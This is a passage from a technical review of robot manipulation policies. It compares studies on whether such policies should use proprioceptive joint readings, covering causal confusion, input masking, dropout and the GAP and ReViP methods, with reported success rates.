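The second row gives a success rate of 87 per cent, but the 47 successes in 60 trials reported above for the same set-up come to 78 per cent. The difference is too small to affect the pattern.

The last row shows a second removal, that of the overhead camera. Removing it raised the policy's success rate from 0 to 100 per cent with the table at 100 cm, from 0 to 80 per cent with the pen holder moved by 20 cm, and from 47 to 87 per cent with the holder's height doubled.

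The overhead camera stays still while the table moves, so its picture changes with the table's height. The wrist cameras move with the hand, so their pictures are nearly the same at every height. The policy may have inferred position from the overhead picture, as it had from the position readings, or it may have handled the unfamiliar picture badly. Either way, removing the readings left a second input that depended on the table's height.

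*Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (Jung and Park, 2026) describes a similar problem in a humanoid robot that has to pick up an apple. From one starting pose, the robot tended to use its right hand even when the apple was on its left. Swapping the values of just two right-arm joints between that pose and another changed which hand it preferred. Removing the joint readings might not fix this, because the robot's cameras also show its arms.

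They addressed this by varying the data. An earlier set of 306 demonstrations had used two starting poses, each always paired with one apple position. A new set of 304 used eight starting poses, each with the apple on both sides, and made the policy much more robust. Adding demonstrations near one pose where the policy did poorly raised success there from 30 to 75 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge two limits of removing the readings. A policy that relies on vision alone can be sensitive to the background, so moving the robot and its table to another room may require more fine-tuning. When a two-armed robot needs only one arm for a task, an unfamiliar view from the idle arm's camera occasionally makes that arm move unexpectedly.

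### Finding the mask by trial

Zhao and colleagues suspected the position readings from the start. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead use trials to choose what to mask, following de Haan and colleagues' method of training one policy under random masks. Their simulated robot picks up a red cube with one arm and passes it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes sit in fixed places during training and are absent in the test.

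An image network turns the camera picture into 153,600 numbers, and each training step hides a random half of them. The rewards earned in trials then determine the final mask, as in the earlier method. The policy always receives the joint readings, so the method as tested could not have prevented the failure at new table heights.

The unmasked policy completed the transfer in 89 per cent of trials with the extra cubes and 23 per cent without them. The masked policy completed it in 96 per cent with the cubes and 82 per cent without. With a randomly chosen mask, the success rate without the cubes was 48 per cent, so training under random masks accounts for about two fifths of the gain and the mask search accounts for the rest. When every number was visible, the same network succeeded in 2 per cent of trials, probably because it had never received more than about half of them at once during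 training.

Varying the number, position and colour of the extra cubes in training did better still, at 91 per cent, when many of the scenes had few cubes. Versions that mostly showed five or six cubes did worse than the mask. The mask therefore suits a designer who can run trials but doesn't know what to vary.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the method does not need each number to describe a separate object. Their theorem shows that the features that cause an action determine it, apart from noise, even if those features influence one another, but it does not show that the search will find them. There are $2^{153{,}600}$ possible masks, and they list the need for more efficient sampling as a limitation.

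### Tasks in which the readings help

None of the 2026 studies discussed here repeats the table-height test, but several measure how much performance a robot loses without its position readings. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, fine-tuned the same pretrained policy with and without these readings on simulated kitchen tasks. On 45 short tasks, the policy without readings succeeded 54.6 per cent of the time. Five ways of supplying the current reading gave success rates between 55.7 and 57.7 per cent, and only the best of these clearly outperformed the policy without readings.

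The readings mattered more in tasks with two or three stages, where the policy without them succeeded in 28.4 per cent of trials and one with the last eight readings succeeded in 39.0 per cent. A control that received eight copies of the current reading succeeded in 30.8 per cent, so most of the benefit came from information about recent movement, which probably helps the robot tell which stage it has reached. Lengthening the history further, to as many as 96 readings, eventually made performance worse, especially with knobs and switches.

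These tests used new episodes of the training tasks, so they show how useful the position readings are when they relate to the right action as they did in training. The results are compatible with the failures at new table heights, where that relationship had changed. Most of the results come from a single training run.

In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) closed a real robot arm's gripper just before it reached a cup, so that the position readings looked like those of a successful grasp while the cameras showed an empty gripper. With the readings, the robot carried on to the destination without the cup in 46 of 50 trials. With the readings set to zero, it did so in 17 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33. But setting them to zero also reduced success in normal operation from 70 to 40 per cent.

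If the policy was trained with the readings and lost them only afterwards, that fall overstates the harm of removing them. Zero is a possible joint angle, so such a policy can respond to a zeroed input as if its arm were in a different position. A policy trained without the readings doesn't have this problem.

The same distinction may explain conflicting results on LIBERO. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports success rates without the readings of 18.2 per cent on tasks with varied objects, 44.0 per cent on tasks with varied goals and 2.0 per cent on long tasks. The policies that Zhao, Lu and colleagues trained without the readings succeeded 96.2, 95.6 and 88.6 per cent of the time on the same three groups. *Let It Be Simple* describes its test as an ablation of one policy's inputs, which suggests that the policy had learned to depend on the readings before they were removed. An engineer can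 find out whether a task needs the readings by retraining the policy without them.

### Keeping the readings but limiting their use

If the readings are useful but the policy may rely on them too much, a designer can withhold them for part of training, as in the nuPlan experiments with dropout. *SLA* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot policy by omitting all the readings from randomly chosen training examples and supplying them when the robot acts. The researchers trained the policy on 50 simulated two-armed tasks in plain scenes and tested it in scenes with varied clutter, lighting, backgrounds and table heights. It succeeded 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 46.0 per cent for the original pretrained policy fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. This gain does not measure the effect of dropout alone, because the method also trains the policy on a large body of other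 robot data and teaches its visual features to match those of a 3D perception model.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, tested when the position readings do harm. They had a policy with only camera images perform an assembly task, but for ten consecutive steps they substituted the actions of a policy that also had the readings. The substitution made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it clearly hurt performance when the arm had to change its motion, for example to locate the part on which it would place another. At those moments the robot needs to see where the object is, and the readings don't contain that information.

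Their method, called GAP, splits each demonstration into stretches of steady motion and trains a small network to estimate the probability $\rho$ that a given moment is a transition. It then slows learning in the part of the policy that processes the readings. If $\omega$ stands for that part's weights, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $L$ for the imitation loss, each update is

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \lambda(1 - \rho)\,\eta\,\nabla_\omega L,$$

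where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. The rest of the network learns at its usual rate, so the cameras have time to become useful before the readings take over.

GAP does not change the loss, so weights that minimise it by memorising trajectories are still a minimum. The method only makes training less likely to reach them. The published algorithm also averages $\rho$ over each batch of 128 moments. If a batch mixes moments at random, this average hardly varies, so much of the effect may come from learning more slowly from the position readings throughout training.

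The table averages the results over eight simulated tasks and adds up 20 trials on each of six real ones.

| Method | Simulated tasks (per cent) | Real tasks (successes in 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 72.6 | 76 |
| Images and readings | 62.8 | 52 |
| Readings randomly masked in training | 73.3 | 70 |
| GAP | 80.7 | 99 |

Removing the readings beat ordinary training on every task, including threading, which demands great precision and which Lu and colleagues cite as a task that needs proprioception. On threading, the policy with images alone succeeded 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.2 per cent for ordinary training with the readings. GAP reached 53.0 per cent, which is the evidence that the readings help. In another task, the robot pushes an object past a wall that can hide the target from the camera. Random masking, the simpler soft remedy, did best on that task at 79.2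 per cent, followed by GAP at 73.6 and removal at 63.2.

GAP also outperformed removal when objects started outside the training range. In threading, for example, it succeeded in 49 per cent of trials, compared with 32 per cent for images alone and 28 per cent for ordinary training with the readings. Unlike raising the table, these tests did not make the readings themselves unfamiliar, because the gripper always started from the same position.

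ReViP, the method that Li and colleagues propose after their test with the cup, keeps the position readings and strengthens the policy's use of vision. A separate vision-language model looks at the scene and describes the stage of the task, for instance that the robot has dropped the cup. The policy uses an encoding of that description to adjust its visual features. On eight simulated tasks in which objects fell, swapped places or moved, success rose from 36 to 59 per cent, or 62 per cent with a larger vision-language model. In tests on a real arm, some of which made the arm drop the object, success rose from 62 to 88 per cent.
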